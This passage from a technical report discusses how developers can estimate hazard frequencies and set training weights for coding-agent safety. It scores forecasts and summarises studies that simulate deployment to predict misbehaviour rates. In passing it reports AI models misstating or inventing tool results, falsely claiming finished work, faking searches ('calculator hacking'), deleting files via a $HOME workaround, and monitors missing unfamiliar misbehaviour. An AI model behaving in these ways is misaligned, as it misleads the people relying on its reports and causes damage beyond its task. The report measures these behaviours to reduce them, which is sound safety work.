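Dasari also found that when training and deployment took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, every second run had to be skipped because the previous one was still in progress. Similarly, a developer that needs five weeks to train and test an agent cannot keep to a four-week schedule.

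Delay also affects the weight, because the weight should match the frequency while the agent is in use rather than at the time of the last count. Suppose training and testing take 8 weeks and the agent is then used for 13. The midpoint of that use is 14.5 weeks after the last count, when growth of 2.1% a week would have made the frequency 36% higher. A developer with a long and steady trend could raise the weight to match, but two scans of the web are too little evidence for that.

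In Dasari's study, updating the model after every example made the choice of policy almost irrelevant, with none of 54 comparisons showing a difference large enough to matter. Updating an agent this often would be hard because every change to the model would need new safety tests. The study also used simple linear classifiers that received the correct label immediately, whereas someone has to review an agent's session to find out whether it was hazardous.

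Neither study involved agents, and none of the work described below on test intervals, label shift or data mixtures tests a revision rule in agent safety training. *CENTRY*, by Banerjee and Raju (2026), is closer in subject. It proposes a probabilistic model that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system and adjusts the system's use of datasets, hardware and models in response. It does not adjust the weights of hazards in training.

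### Lessons from test intervals

Safety engineers in the oil and gas industry have written rules for a similar decision. A plant's emergency shutdown system contains sensors and valves that can fail without anyone noticing until a test or a real emergency. Engineers first set the time between tests using an assumed failure rate, then revise that interval when they have failure counts from the plant. The chance that a component is broken when needed depends on the failure rate multiplied by the test interval, so if the rate halves, the interval can double without raising that chance.

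A 2008 guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives a simple rule for changing the time between equipment tests. Engineers may consider doubling it if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and the observed rate's whole 90% interval lies below the assumed rate. They must halve it if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole 90% interval lies above the assumed rate. In one example, a plant with 800 smoke detectors expected 11 failures in two years and had 2. The observed rate was 0.14 failures per million hours, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.45, and the assumed rate was 0.8, so the plant could consider testing half as often.

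A more flexible version allows smaller steps. It updates the failure rate with a gamma prior, changes the interval in inverse proportion and rounds the result towards the old value. *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase* (Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2009) gives the example of 35 valves tested every 12 months, one of which failed in three years. The updated failure rate was 1.6 per million hours, down from an assumed 2.9. That would allow an interval of 22 months, and the nearest permitted step below that was 18. If no valve had failed, the calculation would have given 43 months, but the interval may not more than double, so the limit would have been 24.

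SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) is the latest update of the 2008 document and still covers both failure rates and test intervals. Hauge and colleagues report that companies have tried the approach in industry projects. These trials show that engineers can use it, but not that its limits are the best ones. SINTEF considers the simple version probably not cost-optimal.

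A developer could apply similar limits to the importance weight. The 30 deletion hazards in 50,000 sessions give an observed rate of 6 per 10,000, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 8.1. The whole interval lies above the assumed rate of 4 per 10,000, but the observed rate is less than twice the assumed rate, so the simple rule would leave the weight at 0.008. The flexible rule would allow an increase to about 0.011.

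A cap on how much a training weight can change in each training run limits the damage from errors in the data. If a logging fault records every hazard ten times, a cap of a factor of two lets the weight at most double in each run until someone finds the fault. The cap also keeps the new agent closer to one that the developer has already tested. However, the weight would need four training runs to catch up with a real tenfold increase. The developer should be able to override the cap once people have read the sessions and confirmed the increase. Until then, the developer can protect users without retraining, for example by making the product require confirmation for deletions.

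It may also make sense to let weights rise faster than they fall, because a count can drop for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a broken log or a labelling model that misses a new kind of deletion. Faults can raise counts too, but a developer is more likely to investigate an unexpected rise than a welcome fall.

Limiting how fast the weight can fall biases it upward. Suppose the true frequency stays at 4 while the estimate alternates between 3 and 5. If the weight can rise freely but fall by at most 10% per run, it will alternate between the values that match frequencies of 5 and 4.5, and will be 19% too high on average. A developer who limits decreases should therefore use a steady estimate. Otherwise, noise will keep the weight too high, and the agent will slowly learn to ask too many questions.

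Vatn adds caution in another way, by using a value that the true failure rate has about a 70% chance of falling below. The approximate formula is (shape + 0.3 × √shape)/rate. For the expert's gamma(2, 0.5) prior, it gives 4.8 hazards per 10,000 sessions instead of 4, and for gamma(32, 5.7) it gives 5.9 instead of 5.6, so the extra margin shrinks as data arrive. A cautious estimate suits a system that has to meet a fixed safety target. In training, the penalty already reflects severity, so using a deliberately high frequency would count the same concern twice.

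SINTEF also warns against relying on the numbers alone. If several failures share a cause, such as a repeated calibration error, engineers should remove the cause instead of testing more often. Likewise, repairing the customer's script that caused 11 of the 30 deletion hazards would be better than retraining the agent.

### What the theory of label shift guarantees

Machine learning researchers have studied changing frequencies as "online label shift". A classifier sorts examples into classes, and the share of each class changes over time while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. For a coding agent, the classes could be sessions with and without a deletion hazard.

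The theory measures success by dynamic regret, which is the total extra loss compared with a learner that always makes the best choice for the current shares. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, give a method whose dynamic regret after T rounds grows no faster than

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where V is the total change in the class shares over all the rounds. The method does not need to know V in advance, and no other method can guarantee a better rate in the worst case. If the shares move at a constant pace, the average regret per round grows with the cube root of that pace. Drift therefore has to be eight times slower to halve the regret.

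That method updates the classifier itself and requires a convex loss function, which most neural networks do not have. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and multiplies its probability for each class by an importance weight, which is the class's current share divided by its share in the training data. The weight is applied after training instead of during it. The method estimates the current shares by averaging over long periods when they change little and short periods when they change a lot. A variant for labelled data retrains only when it detects substantial drift and keeps the same guarantee.

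A developer cannot correct an agent this way, because its behaviour does not come from a single set of class probabilities. But the product might have a separate classifier that decides when to ask for confirmation, which the developer could correct every week without retraining the agent. Suppose the classifier gives a deletion a 0.13% chance of being hazardous, below the break-even chance of 0.17% (one in 600). If deletion hazards become 40% more frequent, the corrected chance is 0.18%, and the product should ask.

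The guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold for an agent. They assume that no new classes appear, so the theory does not cover a kind of hazard that nobody has listed. They also assume that the classifier's error rates are known and constant, because the method uses those rates to infer the true shares from the classifier's labels.

When hazards are rare, a small change in the labelling model's error rates can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the model flags 90% of sessions with a deletion hazard and 0.1% of the others. If 4 sessions per 10,000 contain the hazard, the model flags about 13.6, and correcting for its error rates gives the true figure of 4. If the model then starts to flag 0.12% of ordinary sessions, perhaps because users have begun to write longer scripts, the corrected estimate rises to 6.2 even though the true frequency is still 4. Regular human checks of a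 few flagged and unflagged sessions are therefore as important as the method used to follow the trend. Checking unflagged sessions can reveal hazards that the model misses, but these are so rare that the developer would need a very large sample to measure the miss rate.

### Adjusting the mixture during training

Several methods already change the mixture of training data while a language model is learning, but they are designed for a different goal, so a developer can't leave the weights to them. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) brings several of these methods into one system. DoReMi trains a small model first to find good proportions for the main run, and ODM adjusts the proportions during the run. Both use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text, and neither uses data on how often users need each kind of text. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion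 parameters, both produced better predictions and higher scores on a general knowledge benchmark than the default proportions did.

*Data Mixing Agent*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), trains a small model to choose the proportions, with benchmark scores as its reward. The aim is to teach a language model mathematics without making it forget other subjects. Training one model on mathematics alone raised its average score on mathematics benchmarks from 8.9 to 32.8 but lowered its general score from 52.8 to 41.4. With the mixture chosen by the small model, the scores were 33.0 and 54.0. These results are a good reason to include the full range of hazards in every training run and to retest all of them afterwards, even if only one frequency has changed.

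Such methods could help a developer set the training share, which can reasonably depend on what the agent still finds difficult. The importance weight has to change with the share. If an automatic method cuts the share of deletion hazards from 5% to 2% because the agent has improved, the weight has to rise from 0.008 to 0.02. If the developer leaves the weight at 0.008, the hazard will have only 40% of its proper influence.

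### When retraining changes the counts

Because an agent creates some of its own hazards, retraining can remove them from the counts. Suppose that of 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions, users' requests create 3 and the agent's $HOME workaround creates 1. Once training stops the workaround, a developer who follows the counts will reduce that hazard's weight towards zero. If the next agent starts from an earlier version of the model, it will get almost no training against the workaround, and the hazard may return. The weight will rise again only after new counts arrive and another training run finishes, so the hazard could recur every second or third release.

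The theory of label shift does not cover this problem, because it assumes that the classifier's answers do not influence which examples come next. The closest parallel in SINTEF's guideline is the rule for redesigned components, under which only failures after the redesign count. That rule is right for estimating how often the new agent meets a hazard, but wrong for deciding whether to keep training against a hazard that the training has removed.

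For that decision, the developer needs to know how often the agent would create the hazard without the training. The developer can estimate this by running a version from before the safety training in a sandbox, starting from users' recorded first requests, and counting the hazards it creates. The developer can use this reference frequency to set the weight. The count will be imperfect because the sandbox has no real users who might step in, but it won't fall to zero merely because the training worked. A simpler precaution is to give a minimum weight to every hazard that an earlier version created.

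The choice of count can also reduce the problem. SINTEF advises against judging equipment by the fraction of tests it fails, because that fraction depends on the test interval, which the engineers want to adjust. Failures per hour of operation do not have this flaw. For an agent, a count of damaged files has the same flaw, since training is supposed to reduce it, while a count of hazardous requests mostly avoids it. The developer should therefore keep separate counts for hazards that come from requests and hazards the agent creates, and record the model version for each session.

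Even then, a fall after a release could come from the new agent or from a change among users. A gradual release can separate the two, because some sessions stay on the old version. A fall in both versions suggests that the users changed, while a fall only in the new version suggests that the agent caused it. If a product has a million sessions a week and 5% stay on the old version for four weeks, those sessions will contain about 80 deletion hazards at the old frequency, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 11%. With 10,000 sessions a week, they would contain less than one, so a small product would have to rely on sandbox runs. The comparison also leaves some users with the older agent, which is hard to justify if the developer already knows that it deletes files it shouldn't.

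## How can one find out afterwards which sources predicted well?

Counts from real use correct the current estimate and show how far off each earlier source was. A developer who records those errors at every release can gradually replace guesses about bias with evidence. Established fields do this routinely. Jackson and colleagues give the example of flood models, which analysts can check against flood records. They point out that nobody can yet check models of AI catastrophes this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. Deletion hazards, however, are frequent enough that a developer can check estimates of them within weeks.

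### Freezing the forecasts

Once the counts are known, people can easily find a reason why a favoured source was nearly right. Before release, the developer should therefore record each source's forecast as a full probability distribution, along with the counting rule, the product settings, the dates of the count, and the version and instructions of the labelling model. After release, the developer counts with the same method.

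The developer also needs to compare the sources with a simple baseline, usually the assumption that the rate will stay the same as in the previous release. A source that doesn't predict better than this baseline has added little.

Some parts of a forecast are much quicker to check than the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating components of a risk model when nobody can validate all of it. The estimate of 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions comes from multiplying 2,000 deletion requests by a 1 in 500 chance that a request is hazardous. A log of 1,000 sessions is enough to measure the rate of requests to within about 6%, but the chance that a request is hazardous takes far longer to measure.

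### Scoring a forecast of a count

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the count that occurred. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

Suppose one source forecasts 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions, another forecasts 8, and the developer counts 5 in the first 10,000 sessions. Under the Poisson formula, that count has a probability of 0.156 at a rate of 4 and 0.092 at a rate of 8, so the scores are −1.86 and −2.39. The difference corresponds to odds of only 1.7 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. If the developer counts 50 hazards in 100,000 sessions, the observed rate is the same, but the odds rise to about 200 to 1. For forecasts a and b, the odds after n events in an exposure of E are

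(a/b)ⁿ × e^((b − a)E)

On average, it takes about 10 events to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a correct forecast over one that is twice as high, and about 32 events if the wrong forecast is only 1.5 times as high. Clustered events provide weaker evidence. If the 50 hazards were as clustered as those of the 500 customers in the earlier example, the odds of 200 to 1 would shrink to about 3 to 1.

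A multiplicative error is easier to understand. It is the larger of the forecast and the actual rate divided by the smaller, so if the actual rate is 8, forecasts of 4 and 16 are both off by a factor of 2. With few events, however, even a perfect forecast can look wrong. If the true rate is 4 per 10,000 sessions and the developer observes 10,000 sessions, a forecast of 4 has a 45% chance of looking off by a factor of 1.5 or more. With 100,000 sessions, the chance is about 1.4%. OpenAI now plots its forecasting errors against the range that chance alone would produce 90% of the time. By a rough calculation, that range extends to a factor of 2.1 when the forecast and the actual rate each rest on 10 cases, and to 1.26 when each rests on 100.

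The multiplicative error also does not depend on how confident a forecast was. According to *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020), which cites work by Kolassa, measures such as the average percentage error are unsuitable for counts, and analysts should score the whole predicted distribution. For a gamma forecast of a Poisson rate, the predicted counts follow the negative binomial distribution used earlier to detect conflicts between a prior and the data. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) derives the same formula. Two of the experts described earlier had a mean of 4, but one gave the wide gamma(2, 0.5) and the other the narrow gamma(12, 3). The narrow forecast made 4 hazards in 10,000 sessions 1.5 times as probable as the wide one did, but the wide forecast made 15 hazards 18 times as probable as the narrow one did.

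The 30 hazards in the first 50,000 sessions can be used to score all the sources in the running example:

| Forecast | Mean per 10,000 | Probability of exactly 30 hazards | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search, uncorrected | 20 | 0.00000000015 | −22.6 |
| Earlier product, uncorrected (the baseline) | 3 | 0.0019 | −6.3 |
| Expert's prior | 4 | 0.015 | −4.2 |
| Staff use | 5 | 0.017 | −4.1 |
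| Pooled sources, corrected for bias | 5.1 | 0.028 | −3.6 |

The uncorrected search fails badly because it gave a wrong estimate with very little uncertainty. The corrected pool beats the baseline by odds of 15 to 1, but allowing for clustering would reduce that to less than 2 to 1. The differences between the pool, the expert and staff use are too small to rank them yet. Adding up scores over 50 kinds of hazard would provide more evidence, as long as the same error does not affect all of them.

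*Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends the logarithmic score whenever all the forecasts have known probabilities, as Poisson forecasts do. The score is strictly proper, so only the true distribution gets the best score on average, and an expert gains nothing by exaggerating. It also tends to detect differences between forecasts better than other scores do. However, it harshly penalizes a forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability near zero. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that the penalty becomes infinite if a forecast consists of simulated counts and the actual count never appeared among them. A developer can avoid this by fitting a smooth distribution to the simulated counts or by using the ranked probability score, which gives partial credit to forecasts close to the actual count.

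### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the most thorough published check of this kind for language models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine covered misalignment or signs of it, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The share of replies in each category served as the forecast. After the new model's release, GPT-5 Thinking graded its real replies in the same way.

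The study covered three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts for the first two were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

Over the 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others and any sensible forecast would rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the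 correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

The logarithmic score showed no overall gain over the previous rates either. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were:

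| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common categories largely determine the average. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have come out ahead, and without tool results it would have been much further behind. The researchers had also registered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a typing error that made the baseline look worse than it was. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

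The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

### Accuracy when rates changed

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They argue that forecasts matter most when a rate changes a lot. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change for 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). In three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong, neither model had produced extremist content on the test, so it predicted no change.

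This is good evidence that representative conversations predict large changes better than difficult ones do. But a developer does not know in advance which rates will change a lot. In the other 14 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predicted rates were closer to the actual rates than those from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Its average logarithmic score was also better, with p = 0.006 for the forecasts made blind to the outcome. The researchers then found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they had already seen the outcomes when they corrected it, they do not treat the final result as confirmation.

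Choosing categories by how much their rates actually changed also puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage, because the previous rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 wherever the rate changed by that much. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the other 9. It would be fairer to choose categories using only what the developer knew before release, such as how far the forecast was from the previous rate. The two differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 8 categories, and the forecast was more accurate in 4 of them.

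### Where the errors came from

A forecast could fail because the simulation was unlike the real product or because users had changed what they asked. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the rates in that simulation and the actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. They measured the effect of changes in what users asked by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on old and new conversations.

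The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week even while a model stayed the same, and in the median category this variation was larger than the difference between neighbouring releases. Some of the variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions during the period. The study sampled conversations from a long period, but the variation still suggests using the most recent ones.

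Older public data gave weaker forecasts. When the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation still predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. A coding agent's developer without its own logs could reasonably start from public sessions, but shouldn't assume that the same error factors apply to coding sessions.

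### What this shows about hazard frequency

The study forecast misbehaviour rates, which are the product of hazard frequency and failure probability. Such a forecast can be correct even when both factors are wrong. If a developer expects 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions and a failure probability of 5%, and the true values are 8 and 2.5%, the forecast of 0.2 failures is right, but the importance weight for training would be half of what it should be.

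The comparison of old and new conversations comes closest to a test of hazard frequency, because it keeps the model fixed and changes only the situations. Its error of at most about 2.5 suggests that the mix of situations in ChatGPT was fairly stable between these two releases. It is weaker evidence of stability for a coding agent, because users may start giving it larger tasks as soon as it improves.

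OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by having another model imitate the results of commands, with access to a copy of the code as it was at the time. In a test on about 120,000 internal sessions, a judge asked to pick the real session from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. The simulation also predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size during internal use. This match is encouraging, but it tests the predicted change in misbehaviour rather than the number of hazards users create.

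OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a coding session has 40 messages, 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions is one per 100,000 messages, which is only twice that limit. At a failure probability of 5%, actual deletions would occur once in 2 million messages, a tenth of the limit. It would therefore be easier to count hazardous requests directly in old sessions, which requires no new replies. For hazards that come from users, that count is the previous-rate baseline, so a simulation can improve on the baseline mainly for hazards that the agent creates.

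### Turning past errors into a bias distribution

After several releases, a developer can use each source's past errors to correct the next forecast. Medical researchers have done this with external control groups. In a trial where every patient gets the new drug, researchers sometimes build a comparison group from the health records of other patients. Those patients may differ from trial patients in ways the records do not show.

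Incerti, Bretscher and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies*, measured this bias using 14 comparisons from earlier lung cancer trials. Each trial had its own randomised control group, so they could compare it with a group built from records for the same purpose. Any difference in survival beyond chance had to come from the choice of patients or data. Applied to forecasts of hazard frequency, their model is

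log(actual rate / forecast) ~ Normal(μ, σ² + s²)

Here μ is the average bias, σ measures how much the bias varies from one release to the next, and s² is the sampling variance.

In the cancer trials, the death rate among trial controls was on average 0.907 times the rate among patients from records (95% interval 0.819 to 1.007). Comparing patients on a new drug with patients from records would therefore tend to make the drug look better than it is. The bias varied between trials, with an estimated σ of 0.114. Incerti and colleagues considered an imaginary new trial in which the drug appeared to cut the death rate by 30%. After correction for the bias, the cut was 23% and no longer statistically significant. When they predicted each trial's result from the other 13, the correction removed the predictions' average bias in the drug's favour.

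Fourteen comparisons still left σ uncertain, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.263. One unusual trial had a large effect, and removing it cut the estimate of σ almost in half. AI developers will have far fewer cases. The table below assumes that a source's past errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale:

| Past releases | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | 95% range for the next error, around the average bias |
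|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | A factor of 12 either way |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | A factor of 5.9 either way |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 | A factor of 3.5 either way |
| 14 | 0.7 to 1.6 | A factor of 3.1 either way |

If the developer knew the average bias and the standard deviation exactly, the range would be a factor of 2.7 either way.

OpenAI's own forecasts illustrate the problem. For harassment, the actual rates in the three releases were 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 times the forecasts. A developer could reasonably multiply the next forecast by 1.8, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 2.3 for the next ratio. But sampling noise alone should have spread these ratios more widely, so their close agreement is partly luck. For sexual content, the ratios were 0.8, 2.3 and 1.2. Their average is 1.3, but the 95% range for the next ratio is 0.09 to 19, so the three releases are almost no help in predicting the next error.

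Pooling categories helps less than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts in one release are not independent tests. One fault in the simulation can lower many of them at once. Of the 27 disallowed-content forecasts in the three releases, 18 were too low, including 7 of the 9 for GPT-5.1.

With so few releases, the developer should use past errors to update the assessors' judgement, not replace it. The assessors expected the log search to be about 4 times too high, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Suppose that combines a standard deviation of 0.9 for the average bias with one of 0.45 for variation between releases. If telemetry then shows that the search was 6, 8 and 5 times too high at three releases, the expected bias rises to a factor of 6 and the overall standard deviation falls to about 0.5. In the pooling method described earlier, the search could then count as almost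 4 events instead of 1.

If the two numbers are swapped, so that the bias varies a lot between releases, the standard deviation hardly falls and the search still counts as only about 1 event. The three errors are closer together than this assumption would usually produce, but it would produce errors this close about 7% of the time. The developer therefore has to choose a prior for the variation, and the choice affects the result. In simulations by Incerti and colleagues with as few as four past studies, a wide prior gave estimates without systematic bias and 95% intervals that contained the true value more than 95% of the time. A prior that favoured small variation gave narrower intervals and lower coverage.

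A simpler correction needs only one earlier release. If the simulation has the same bias each time, the developer can multiply the old model's actual rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's simulated rate. For the nine disallowed-content categories that Williams and colleagues could compare with challenging prompts, this would have given a typical error of 1.39 for GPT-5.4, compared with 1.48 for the plain simulation and 1.65 for the previous rate. Nine categories are too few to establish that the correction is more accurate. OpenAI now compares simulations with each other in this way when it predicts changes.

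Incerti and colleagues warn that it is not obvious which past studies are similar enough to include, and that analysts who adjust their methods after seeing the outcomes may underestimate the bias. A developer must likewise choose which past releases to include. A release that came with a new sandbox or a new group of users may be of little use for judging predictions about the next one, but the developer should decide whether to include it before looking at its prediction errors.

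### What can distort the comparison

Telemetry measures the frequency of hazards imperfectly. If the labelling model finds 70% of deletion hazards, a true frequency of 5.7 per 10,000 sessions appears as about 4. An expert who forecast 5.7 would seem to be 43% too high, and the developer would wrongly lower the expert's next forecast. A simulation that uses the same labelling model would look accurate because it misses the same hazards. Agreement between a forecast and a telemetry count therefore doesn't show that either is correct.

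OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much detection can vary. OpenAI's monitor gave the correct severity level or higher in 97.6% of runs on 21 real sessions that people had rated as serious, but in only 69% of runs on 63 borderline ones. OpenAI also removed each category's description from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new kind of misbehaviour. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it placed 95% at the next level down or higher. A developer who compares sources across hazards should expect telemetry to undercount unfamiliar hazards most, and should have people review a random sample before treating its counts as correct.

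Changes in method can make a forecast impossible to score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. It had also merged the harassment and hate categories in its challenging prompts. thezvi complained in the blog post *GPT-5.6* that many of the measurements could not be compared with those in earlier system cards. Improvements like these are worth making, and the developer can help keep results comparable by running the old labelling model on a small sample alongside the new one. It can also relabel old sessions with the new method if privacy rules allow it to keep them.

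A source can look best by luck. Suppose five sources are equally good, each with a typical error of about 40%. After one release, the closest one will usually be within about 8% of the actual rate. A developer who then gives that source most of the weight will probably find it less accurate at the next release. It is safer to score every source at every release and change the weights slowly.

The most awkward distortion comes from acting on a forecast, because doing so changes the rate that was forecast. OpenAI reports that its simulations have already informed mitigations and deployment decisions. Suppose a source correctly forecasts 8 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions, and the developer responds with a sandbox that prevents three quarters of them. Telemetry then shows 2 per 10,000, and the forecast appears to have been four times too high. If the developer adds that error to the bias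 distribution, it will wrongly discount the source's next forecast because it acted on the last one.

To avoid this, the developer can record each forecast together with the product settings it assumes. If the settings change before release, the source should give a second forecast for the new settings, and the developer should compare only that one with the count. Scoring the original forecast requires an estimate of what would have happened without the change. A log of the deletions the sandbox blocked provides part of this estimate if people check which of them would have destroyed something valuable. If the developer cannot make the estimate, it should leave the original forecast unscored.
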